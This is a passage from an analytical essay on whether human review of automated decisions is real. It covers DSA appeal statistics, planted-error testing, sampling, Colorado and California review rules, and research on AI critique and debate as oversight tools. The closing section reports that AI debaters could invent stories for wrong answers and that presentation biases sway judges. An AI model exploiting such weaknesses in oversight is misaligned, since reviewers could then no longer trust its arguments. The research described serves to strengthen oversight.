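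The platforms' reports show how far the two rates can differ. Large platforms must state the precision of their automated moderation, the share of flagged posts that actually broke the rules. Subtracting this precision from 100% gives the platform's own estimate of how often its flags are wrong. The table compares these estimates, from Trujillo and colleagues, with the reversal rates that Maynard compiled for the same half-year.

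| Platform | Automated flags that were wrong, by its own estimate | Complaints it reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 2.4% | 46.2% |
| Snapchat | 6% | 11.8% |
| YouTube (flags exclude advertisements) | 13.7% | 9.6% |

TikTok is the least accurate of the three when judged by reversals, but the most accurate by its own estimate. Its two figures are also hard to reconcile. It reversed about 7.1 million decisions on appeal, but its estimated error rate of 2.4% implies only 6.2 million mistakes among the 259 million restrictions it reported making on its own initiative. Some of the complaints may have concerned posts that TikTok left up, or decisions by its staff. TikTok may also have reversed correct decisions, or overestimated its accuracy.

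Marketplaces reverse their decisions far more often. The clothing seller Shein did so in 93.5% of complaints and Google Shopping in 90.3%. If a trader wins by sending a missing document, the original decision may have been reasonable on the evidence the platform had.

### Who appeals, and how often

TikTok users left more than nine in ten restrictions unchallenged in the second half of 2025. The company handled 15.4 million complaints, equal to about 6% of the restrictions it reported making on its own initiative, or 9% of the smaller number it filed in the database.

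Across all the largest platforms, Maynard counts 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome, and platforms reversed their decisions in 39.1% of these cases. Maynard counts another 17.8 million complaints at Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes. The database now holds 3.8 billion statements, so these 63 million complaints suggest that users appeal fewer than 2% of decisions. This estimate is rough because the database figure covers a later period and many smaller platforms.

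Outside bodies received only 14,989 disputes in the same half-year, about one for every 3,000 complaints that platforms had decided. Some users may be satisfied with the platform's second answer, but others have probably never heard of the outside bodies. Appeals Centre Europe complains that platforms do too little to tell people about these bodies.

Clumsy forms also put people off. The European Commission announced on 30 November 2026 that Meta has four months to make it easier to report illegal posts and challenge decisions on Facebook and Instagram (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*,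 considers the improvements superficial because they leave problems such as wrongful account bans unsolved.

People who take disputes to an outside body differ from typical users. Appeals Centre Europe received 12,400 disputes within its remit in the year to March 2026. Users wanted an account restored in 44% of them and a post restored in 16%. In another 39%, people and organisations wanted the platform to take something down.

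Three organisations that document hate speech brought more than 1,000 of the roughly 2,900 disputes in which the centre saw the material. The centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of their disputes. One of the three, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its cases, most of them about posts in Slovak. This suggests that platforms moderate Slovak poorly, which the database can't show. However, digiQ picked posts that it believed broke the rules.

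Such groups know the platforms' rules better than most individuals do, and by collecting many cases they can find patterns that one user would miss. Their success has had little practical effect so far. The centre knows of only a handful of these cases in which platforms carried out the centre's decisions.

### Rulings without the evidence

An outside body has to see a post to judge a dispute about it. The platform often doesn't send the post, and the Appeals Centre may then rule for the user by default.

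| Basis of the Appeals Centre's decision | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| It saw the material and sided with the user | 1,714 | 17% |
| It saw the material and sided with the platform | 1,193 | 12% |
| The platform sent nothing, so the user won by default | 7,378 | 72% |

The centre's headline figure of 59% disagreement with platforms covers only the first two rows. With the defaults included, users won 88% of cases. If the centre had seen everything, it might have rejected anywhere from 17% to 88% of platform decisions.

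The gap is widest for account suspensions, which matter a great deal to people who earn their living online. The centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes but received the material in fewer than 150, and it sided with the user in about 35% of those. A user's win by default is therefore poor evidence that the suspension was wrong.

Maynard's tally shows that platforms lost 85.5% of the outside disputes decided in the second half of 2025. Maynard leaves open whether stronger cases are the ones that reach outside review or platforms judge their own decisions too leniently in internal reviews. Default rulings against platforms that sent no evidence are probably also part of the explanation.

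In *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, Eder, Russo and colleagues report a similar pattern at User Rights, a Berlin dispute body where some of them work. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases. But among cases where a platform had restricted a post and should have supplied that post, User Rights decided 66% on the basis of missing information. The Commission did not say in its announcement whether its 52% includes such rulings.

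Platforms give several explanations. Some tell the Appeals Centre that they can't locate the content. YouTube objected that the centre lacked privacy safeguards for users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia's *YouTube criticised for poor cooperation in EU content dispute cases*, though the two have since signed a data-sharing agreement. Eder and colleagues add that some platforms struggle to trace their own decisions from start to finish. That is worse than a slow reply, because if a platform can't find the post behind a suspension, its own staff can't check the reason either.

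A user who wins a dispute may still see no change. At User Rights, complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok but in fewer than 7% of those against Meta's platforms. A platform can ignore a default ruling, so it has little to lose by withholding the evidence. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, which outside researchers completed in November 2026, concludes that the system is operational and developing, but that its effectiveness depends partly on platforms and dispute bodies cooperating in good faith.

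### What outsiders can learn from the database

Researchers who can't see the posts can still compare what platforms submit to the database with what they publish in their own reports. Trujillo and colleagues compared the two counts, which should match, for restrictions that platforms made on their own initiative to enforce their terms.

| Platform, second half of 2025 | In the database | In its own report |
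|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
| YouTube, excluding advertisements | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Facebook's report and database entries show fairly similar numbers of restrictions, but YouTube's report contains more than 170 times as many as its database entries. X filed almost nothing for the first 56 days of the period, and half of its later statements arrived about a month or more after the decision. A researcher who relied on the database alone would get a badly distorted picture of some platforms.

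Papaevangelou and Votta are more hopeful. They analysed 439 million statements from the database's first months and found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions uniformly across Europe, and that automated decisions were faster. They acknowledge the database's shortcomings but argue that it lets researchers and civil society observe platforms in a way that was impossible before. For example, researchers noticed that X described its moderation as entirely manual in the database while admitting in its reports that it used automation.

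This is useful scrutiny of how honestly platforms describe their work, but it doesn't test the reasons they give users. A researcher can prove that two totals disagree without learning whether a particular photograph should have stayed up. The inconsistencies may shrink. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* reports that officials and platforms discussed them on 2 December 2026, and that participants promised to cooperate on publishing the most accurate data possible.

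### Limits on mass complaints

Article 23 of the Act requires platforms, after a warning, to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who often files manifestly unfounded ones. According to Maynard, the largest platforms imposed about 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, and YouTube imposed 1.52 million of them. YouTube issued more than one suspension for every five complaints it decided, a surprisingly high rate for a rule aimed at people who complain often. YouTube may count suspensions differently from other platforms, or it may be quick to classify complaints as unfounded, but the totals are not enough to tell which.

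Platforms also worry about the outside dispute bodies. In December 2025 a partnership whose members include Google, Meta and TikTok warned of abuse and escalating costs (MLex, *Online platforms warn EU content-dispute system at risk of abuse, needs clarity*, 2025). *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU's Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026), written from that partnership's perspective, blames the fees. Platforms pay for each dispute even when they win, while users pay nothing. Users can choose among eleven bodies, so a body that charged them would lose business to the others. Hungary's body charged users about €10 until its regulator abolished the fee in March 2026.

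The objection has some experimental support. Before the Act, Fiala and Husovec tested an outside dispute process in a laboratory game imitating content moderation. The process made platforms' decisions more accurate, but in that version rulings were binding and complainants paid a significant fee, which was refunded if they won. In the present system, users pay no fee and platforms can ignore the rulings, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well that system improves moderation.

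Free disputes also give the bodies a reason to attract users by ruling for them, the opposite of the incentive in the Medicare pilot, which pays for refusals. But a fee would discourage people with good cases as well as bad ones, and disputes are rare, at one for every 3,000 complaints. Their number could rise quickly, since the Appeals Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025.

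Chatbots could speed up that growth, as they have already added to the workload of many courts and tribunals. There appear to be no published figures on how many appeals AI writes. If it helped raise TikTok's appeal rate from 6% to 30%, staff would have a fifth as much time for each complaint unless TikTok hired more people. Suspensions under Article 23 would do little about this, because they target individuals who complain repeatedly, not millions of people who each send one plausible appeal. Some of those people would have good cases they could not have explained without help.

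### Nearly 50 million corrections, and the decisions nobody tested

The defenders' strongest evidence for the Act is that platforms reversed nearly 50 million decisions in two years, usually without anyone needing a lawyer or paying a fee. These reversals can't all be attributed to the Act, because many platforms already offered appeals voluntarily, as Sullivan and colleagues point out. But platforms could withdraw those appeals until the Act made them a right.

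Appeals also make good use of scarce reviewers. If staff spent four minutes on each of the 45.3 million complaints in Maynard's tally, the platforms would need about 3,400 full-time reviewers, compared with 280,000 to check every statement. Because users appeal decisions they believe are wrong, an hour spent on appeals probably corrects more mistakes than an hour spent on randomly chosen cases.

Critics can answer that, at the current rate, platforms file another 50 million statements every two and a half days, and nobody tests most of the reasons in them. An unchallenged reason may still be a good one, since a spammer may open another account instead of appealing. But a user who gives up because the reason is too vague to show which rule applies looks the same in the statistics. To tell the two apart, someone would have to re-examine a random sample of unappealed decisions.

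## How to find out whether review is real: planted errors, samples and burdens of proof

Re-examining a random sample of decisions shows how many were wrong. It shows less about the reviewers who approved them, because a reviewer who never opens a file has a good record as long as the system is right. An office can test its reviewers directly by planting errors, which means slipping cases it knows to be wrong into their queues. Colorado's regulators have instead tried requiring an organisation to prove that a person really made the decision.

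### Fake weapons in real luggage

Airport X-ray screening already uses planted errors. A software feature called threat image projection adds a picture of a fictional weapon or other threat at unpredictable moments, then immediately shows the screener whether they caught it. The European Union's guide to human oversight recommends this as a model for people who supervise automated decisions, since it keeps them alert and gives them feedback they would seldom otherwise get.

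Screeners need the tests because real threats are rare. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in pictures of jumbled objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who nearly always answer "nothing there" stop looking sooner and want stronger evidence before they say they have found something.

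Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were slips of the finger. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, they let people take back their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But several remedies failed in *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007). A short burst of practice with frequent targets and full feedback did work, keeping people careful for a while after targets became rare again.

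Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms showing cancer into the normal work of a breast-screening service over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of them, compared with 12% when they saw the same images in a set where half the patients had cancer.

Reading a file is different from searching a picture, since a housing official can work down a checklist. Nobody appears to have measured how the rarity of errors affects this kind of work. Still, only 2% of the housing office's drafts are wrong, and each improvement to the software would make errors rarer.

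### Measuring an official's detection rate

Suppose each of the housing office's ten reviewers checks 90 files a day, at four minutes each, and two of those files contain planted errors. After 20 working days, each reviewer has seen 40 planted errors. A reviewer who caught 32 has a measured detection rate of 80%, with a margin of about 12 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to distinguish a careful reviewer from one who catches half the errors, but not to rank two good ones. For the ten reviewers together, with 400 planted errors, the margin falls to about four points.

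The test takes each reviewer eight minutes a day. The office checks 20 fewer real files, so it misses about one more real error every three days. It should also plant some drafts it knows are correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

Choosing which errors to plant is harder. Beck and colleagues found that people catch altered digits far more often than mistakes about the rules, so an office that planted only typing errors could report an excellent detection rate while still sending out most of its wrongful refusals. Real mistakes that tenants exposed on appeal, with the names and dates changed, are better to plant. Even these overstate reviewers' ability a little, because people have already found them.

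Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful, because it roughly doubles the share of wrong files that each reviewer sees, from 2% to about 4%. That would be welcome, but the office can't assume that the measured rate would last if it stopped planting errors.

A single test before launch would not be enough. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes research in which people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers. When such a system later went wrong, they were worse at noticing even obvious errors. Spatola therefore wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after using the system repeatedly.

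Planting errors means the office deceives its staff about particular files, though it can tell new staff that planted files exist and how it will use the results. If it uses the results for discipline, reviewers have a reason to learn what a planted file looks like and warn each other. Using the results for training gives reviewers less to fear, and a union is more likely to agree to it. The software also has to stop planted refusals from reaching anyone, and each planted file needs invented contact details in case a reviewer phones the tenant.

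Planting cases would be harder in courts. A planted case on a judge's live list would need fictional parties and fabricated evidence, and it would be hard to reconcile with judicial independence. A court could instead ask judges to decide closed cases as an exercise, but judges who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual.

Paired review avoids the deception of planted errors. The European Union's guide describes a "four-eyes principle", under which two people check the same decision, either in turn or separately. If they work separately, their results can also be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose Ana finds 12 wrong drafts in a batch and Ben finds 10, with 8 in common. Ben caught 8 of Ana's 12, which suggests that he catches about 67% of errors, and Ana caught 8 of Ben's 10, which suggests that she catches about 80%. The batch then contains about 12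 × 10 / 8 = 15 errors. They found 14 between them, so both missed about one.

This calculation assumes that an error Ana misses is no harder than average for Ben. If neither knows the clause on tax refunds, both will miss every error that depends on it, and the estimate will be too favourable. Planted errors can expose a blind spot the whole staff shares, if whoever writes them doesn't share it.

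### Three thousand cases

For an error rate, as opposed to a detection rate, an office can rely on a random sample. The number of cases it needs is roughly:

**n = z² × p × (1 − p) / m²**

Here p is the expected error rate, m is the margin the office will accept, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, which means that 95 of every 100 such samples would give a range that includes the true rate. For an error rate near 2% and a margin of half a percentage point:

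**n = 1.96² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005² ≈ 3,012**

The formula does not include the total number of decisions, so a housing office with 2.5 million decisions a year and the online platforms that file 21 million statements a day would both need about 3,000 cases. The total matters only when the sample is a large part of it, as with a single day's 10,000 decisions, for which about 2,300 cases would be enough. Greater precision costs more money, because halving the margin of error quadruples the sample.

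The margin of error accounts only for chance in which decisions were sampled. If the true error rate is 2% and the people who check the sample catch 80% of errors, they will report a rate of about 1.6%. A larger sample will narrow the margin but won't correct the undercount. Planted errors can be used to correct it because they show what share of errors the checkers catch. Dividing 1.6% by 80% gives 2%, assuming that the checkers rarely mark a correct decision as wrong.

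The office could also check the sample more thoroughly by having three people each read all 3,012 files. At the pace of the Los Angeles audit, this would take about 2,120 hours, or a little over one person's working year, which an agency that makes millions of decisions can afford.

Averages can hide a small group that the system treats badly. The table shows what a sample of 3,012 reveals about groups of different sizes, assuming each group's error rate is also about 2%.

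| Group's share of all cases | Cases in the sample | Margin for that group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,012 | 0.5 points |
| 10% | about 301 | 1.6 points |
| 5% | about 151 | 2.2 points |
| 1% | about 30 | 5.0 points |

A margin of five percentage points around 2% is nearly useless, and the formula becomes unreliable with so few cases because it allows error rates below zero. If the system got 10% of decisions wrong for tenants in the smallest group, five times the average, a sample of 30 would still contain no errors about 4% of the time. Finding one or two errors would also reveal little about the true error rate.

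To measure the small group as precisely as the whole, the office has to draw about 3,000 cases from that group alone. It can do this only if its records identify the group's members. For groups defined by ethnicity or disability, it may have to collect sensitive information or ask for volunteers.

Sampling does very little for the person wrongly refused. When 3,012 of 2.5 million cases are sampled, a tenant's chance of being included is about one in 830. The European Union's guide also notes that reviewers look at sampled decisions after they take effect, so the harm may already have happened. If the sample exposes a pattern, such as software that counts tax refunds as income, the office can search all its files for refunds and reopen those cases. But a tenant still has to appeal if the software misread their bank statement in a way that affected nobody else.

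### Choosing which cases to read

Reviewers who want to correct errors as well as count them should look where errors are common or do the most harm. Suppose 3,000 of the housing office's 10,000 daily decisions are refusals, and 120 of the 200 errors are among those refusals. Reviewers still have time for 900 files and catch 80% of the errors they see.

| How the office picks 900 files | Wrong refusals caught | Wrong approvals caught |
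|---|---|---|
| At random from all decisions | about 9 | about 6 |
| Refusals only | about 29 | 0 |
| 810 refusals and 90 files at random | about 27 | fewer than 1 |

Reading only refusals doubles the number of corrections. It also targets the more serious errors, since a family may lose its home over a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful approval costs the city some money. But the office would learn nothing about its approvals, and it could not use the error rate among refusals as its overall rate. The last plan makes about two fewer corrections a day, but its 90 random files a day add up to a sample of 3,000 in about seven weeks.

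Refusals aren't always the dangerous decisions. When Spanish police use VioGén, the worst mistake is to rate a woman's risk too low, so low ratings deserve the closest review. Colorado's draft rules tied review to severity more directly. According to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*, they entitled a person who was refused something to a human review when this was "commercially reasonable", and reversed the presumption for severe and irreversible denials of basic human needs.

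The European Union's guide recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Confidence scores can work well, as they did in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, but they fail when the system is consistently wrong. Software that always treats tax refunds as income may give a high score every time, so a reviewer who saw only low-scoring cases would never see these errors. Checking the random files as well gives the reviewer a chance to catch them.

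### Colorado's presumption

An agency can run all these tests voluntarily, but one that benefits from quick refusals may prefer not to know the result. Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, puts some pressure on such organisations. It applies to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people. The fields it covers include jobs, housing, lending, health care, insurance and public benefits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The Colorado General Assembly defined consumers to include job applicants and employees.

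After rejecting an applicant, the employer has to tell them what part the technology played. The employer therefore has a reason to say that a human made the decision and that the score hardly mattered. The applicant can't disprove this, because only the employer knows what the recruiter looked at.

The rules that the state's attorney general adopted on 19 November 2026 deal with this by presuming influence. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, quotes the adopted text, which works as follows:

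1. A tool produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person.
2. The employer looks at it before or while deciding.
3. The law presumes that the output materially influenced the decision.
4. The employer can rebut this with evidence about the person who decided: that they independently reviewed substantial other information, had the time reasonably necessary to do so, had the authority to conduct their own review, and knew the subject.

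In an example from the rules, a hiring manager interviews the candidates, reads their work samples and also sees their AI scores. The presumption applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else cannot rebut it.

The requirement about time is an important addition. In August the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions of the test. In one, an output was negligible only if its effect was trivial, and the examples of rebuttal evidence included a judgement the decision-maker recorded before the output was available. In the other, which the department chose, the test was whether the output was a substantial factor. That version's list covered other information, authority and subject knowledge, but not time. Under the adopted wording, an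 insurer whose records showed 1.2 seconds per claim, as Cigna's reportedly did, would struggle to rebut the presumption.

If an employer can't rebut it, the Act's duties apply. According to Staney, a rejected candidate must receive a disclosure within 30 days, and an employer has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review. AI may not assist in the review. The August draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), also required the disclosure to describe the role of any human reviewer and to give specific reasons. A reference to the organisation's "internal standards or policies" would not be enough.

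The presumption settles only whether the law covers the tool, not whether the decision was wrong or discriminatory. Only the attorney general, not applicants, can enforce the law, and only after giving the employer 60 days to fix the problem. At the start of December the rules were not yet final, and a court had suspended enforcement until two weeks after it rules on the AI company xAI's challenge to the law.

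### California's corroboration rule and the Uber rulings

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, which applies from 1 July 2027. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire a worker. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as personnel records, the worker's work or interviews with witnesses. A reviewer who can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, must not let the employer use it. The worker gets a notice afterwards and can ask for a description of the data. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and workers can't sue.

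The governor had vetoed an earlier bill in 2025, complaining that it required notices even for harmless tools. SB 947 dropped the requirement to tell workers in advance which systems an employer would use.

European data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, so courts have to decide whether a human was meaningfully involved. Dutch courts have disagreed about what this takes. In 2021 the Amsterdam district court accepted that Uber's staff were meaningfully involved in blocking drivers suspected of fraud. In 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal found that Uber had not shown that the staff's role was much more than symbolic.

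The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that software had temporarily blocked drivers it flagged for suspected fraud and permanently removed some with low ratings. The authority found that Uber had fully automated these decisions and had not told drivers so. The authority says the violations have ended. Uber is appealing the fine, which it considers disproportionate, and says people are now involved and drivers can challenge a deactivation.

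The rules differ mainly in what makes them apply to a decision. California's privacy regulations are separate from SB 947 and take effect on the same day as Colorado's Act.

| Rule | When it applies | What human review must involve |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's rules | The decision-maker saw the output, unless evidence rebuts its influence | Other substantial information, enough time, authority, subject knowledge |
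| California's SB 947 | The employer relied primarily on the system to discipline or fire someone | Other information that supports the output |
| California's privacy regulations | The system made a significant decision without human involvement | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it with other information, authority to change the decision |
| European data protection law, as applied to Uber | Software alone made a decision with serious effects | More than a symbolic part in the decision |

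SB 947 gives employers more leeway than Colorado's rules do. An employer that describes its system as one factor among several may avoid the duty to corroborate, whereas Colorado requires an answer if the recruiter has simply seen the score. The word "corroborate" also encourages reviewers to look for support. A manager who searches a long personnel file for something consistent with a low productivity score will often find it. SmarterArticles adds that the reviewer may be checking the machine's conclusion against the machine's own numbers.

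Hennis proposes that reviewers overrule the system often enough to prove that they can. This would be a poor rule to enforce, because reviewers could meet it by changing correct decisions.

### Employers' objections

Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, makes the most substantial objection to Colorado's approach. The draft rules of October 2026 presumed that a tool's output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had seen the output and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation and gives employers less reason to pay for review, because the presumption applies even when a trained reviewer independently reaches the same answer as an accurate tool.

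Crenshaw is right that agreement with a tool doesn't prove the tool caused the decision. If a recruiter working alone would agree with a good tool on 85 of 100 applicants, the tool can have changed the outcome for at most 15 of them, yet agreement on the other 85 would look the same as agreement the tool caused. But a presumption only determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer has that evidence. The presumption also seems to give employers a reason to carry out real reviews, since a real review rebuts it. In the adopted wording that Staney quotes, agreement isn't part of the trigger, and a decision that contradicts the output is now one kind of rebuttal evidence. That removes the apparent penalty for agreeing with an accurate tool, though the presumption now covers more decisions.

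CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked Colorado to narrow the Act by presuming that it doesn't cover general-purpose AI tools when a human keeps full authority to decide. Having a human in the loop would again have been enough for an exemption, with no need to show what that human did. Consumer groups including EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, pressed for stronger rules.

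Employers also object to the cost and the timetable. Crenshaw asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties, and criticised the department for publishing no cost estimate. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar complaints from banking and other industries. SmarterArticles quotes Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer, as saying of the Californian laws that having "10 hoops you have to jump through per tool" did not reflect reality.

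Recording each review takes time, even for honest employers. If a recruiter needs one minute to record what they looked at, 200 applicants add more than three hours. Venable's *Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) notes that employers must keep records showing compliance for at least three years. An employer could save some of this effort by having recruiters record a first opinion before they see the score. That opinion would also be better evidence than a note written later.

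A more serious weakness is that Colorado's evidence covers the conditions of review but not its results. Most of the American judges who overruled risk scores had time, authority and legal knowledge, and still did no better than chance. An employer can also ask a chatbot to write convincing review notes. The share of planted errors a reviewer catches would be harder to fake. If a recruiter had rejected 32 of 40 planted bad recommendations, that would be good evidence that their agreement with other recommendations was not automatic, and would answer Crenshaw's point about causation. Colorado's October draft let employers offer other evidence from the time of the decision, so such a record might count, but none of these laws appears to require one.

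The Act also exempts tools that people use solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft or present information for human review, and no rule about evidence can fix that. A recruiter who reads an AI summary of each application, with no score attached, may therefore fall outside the law, even if the summary omits the one job that qualified the applicant.

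## Using AI to check AI-supplied reasons

A recruiter who reads only a summary of an application can't notice that it left out a job. A second AI system could compare the summary with the full application and point out the missing job in seconds. The main reply to pessimism about human scrutiny is that if machines produce more reasons than people can read, machines can also test those reasons and direct people to the doubtful ones. Researchers have studied two ways of doing this, critique and debate, mostly in the hope of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. A housing official with 22 seconds per file has a similar problem, but lacks time rather than knowledge.

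### Critique: a list of flaws to confirm

In the housing office, critique would take three steps:

1. The first system drafts the refusal and the reason for it.
2. A second model gets the draft, the file and the rules. It lists every flaw it can find and cites the page that shows each one.
3. A reviewer looks up each alleged flaw and either corrects the draft or dismisses the objection.

For the mistaken rent letter, a good critique would be that the March total includes a $350 tax refund, which the scheme excludes. The reviewer could confirm this from one line of the bank statement and one clause of the rules.

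In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people looking for flaws in summaries found about 50% more when they had a model's critiques. At OpenAI, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to criticise computer code. The models caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but they also invented some. A person working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and invented fewer, so the person helped mainly by removing false objections.

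False objections matter a great deal in an overloaded office. Suppose a critic flags 90% of the housing system's 200 daily errors. Reviewers read the flagged files first, at four minutes each. As before, they have time for 900 files and catch 80% of the errors in the files they read. All these rates are invented.

| Correct decisions wrongly flagged | Files flagged | Errors caught per day | Errors that escape |
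|---|---|---|---|
| No critic, random 900 files | none | about 14 | about 186 |
| 2% | 376 | about 145 | about 55 |
| 10% | 1,160 | about 112 | about 88 |

With the more precise critic, reviewers finish the flagged files and have time for 524 others, but with the less precise one they can't finish the flagged files. Both critics still multiply the number of errors reviewers catch, which no plausible amount of extra training or hiring would do as cheaply.

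Scientific conferences have tried AI critique on a large scale. At AAAI-26, people valued AI reviews that flagged technical errors human reviewers had overlooked, but complained of nitpicking, misreadings and extra work, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes a randomized trial at ICLR 2025 in which an AI system commented on problems such as vague criticism in more than 20,000 human reviews. Reviewers could ignore the comments. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that 27% of reviewers updated their reviews, which became 80 words longer and more informative. More informative reviews are easier for authors to answer, but the trial doesn't show that reviewers judged the papers more accurately.

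### Debate: two arguments before a human judge

In debate, two models, often copies of the same one, defend opposite answers, such as "the tenant qualifies" and "the tenant does not qualify". Each writes an argument, reads the other's and replies, usually over three rounds. A human judge then picks an answer. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the theory that when the two sides are equally capable, defending a false claim is harder than exposing it.

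*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known success of AI debate. Two models that had the text of a science-fiction story argued for different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but software marked every quotation that matched its text. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time. The figure was 60% for people who saw only the question and 78% for people who heard from a single AI adviser, which was made to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

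Later experiments tested people who already had beliefs about the claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge factual claims about the disease. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people on little-known developments in science and technology, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic.

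| Experiment | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after one adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (separate group for "before") | 60% → 88% | 60% → 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

Debate did better than one adviser each time, but the gains were smaller in the later experiments. Khan and colleagues limit their finding to debates with verified evidence, because a debater could otherwise invent a story to suit the wrong answer. The Default Assistant's text search in Los Angeles serves the same purpose as this verification. In the COVID-19 experiment, debate's advantage over the adviser was not significant among sceptics, and each claim took about 11 minutes, nearly three times as long as the Los Angeles court has for a whole case. In the 2026 experiment, the debate group began with lower accuracy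 and so had more room to improve. With about 100 people in each condition, chance could explain the final nine-point gap between the two groups. When several judges' votes were combined, with more weight for confident judges, accuracy reached 65%, but an office short of reviewers can't easily assign several to each case.

The comparison with a single adviser also makes debate look better than it would in practice, because real AI systems are seldom wrong half the time. A harder test is whether people do better than they would by accepting the AI's answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people four difficult questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The AI's answers were right 75% of the time. People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after questioning the AI, so they would have done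 better by accepting its answers.

Half of those participants had first read the AI's arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the AI was wrong, but did not significantly improve their results overall. The models dated from 2023, and better ones might argue more usefully. An agency that relies on reviewers mainly to stop wrongful refusals might still value arguments on both sides, because they helped when the AI was wrong.

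No published trial appears to have tested debate with officials deciding real cases. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) comes closer to court work than most studies. It used published Korean judgments and AI "lawyers" built to help legal professionals detect overlooked innocence. Active investigators assessed whether the arguments were legally valid. Valid arguments are useful, but a judge who reads them may still decide wrongly.

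Style and speaking order can also sway the judges of a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found that changing only how one side presented its case moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points. They also found that people were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first, but 41% when it spoke second.

Reviewers may do better with evidence alone than with evidence and a verdict. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people judged whether AI-written sentences were accurate. The study focused on 280 sentences about which its AI fact-checker was least confident. Search results and quotations raised people's accuracy on these from 69% to 73%. When the display added the AI's reasoning and verdict, people did worse on sentences the AI had misjudged, and a one-round debate did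 not improve accuracy. As people became more practised, even the quotations stopped helping, and a display with verdicts and confidence scores left them less accurate than working alone. A critic in the housing office should therefore point to the refund and the clause, and leave the conclusion to the reviewer.

An agency without enough human judges might use a cheaper AI model to judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tested this with several models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though chance could explain that drop, and a small open model's fell from 72% to 48%.

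### When the checker makes the same mistakes

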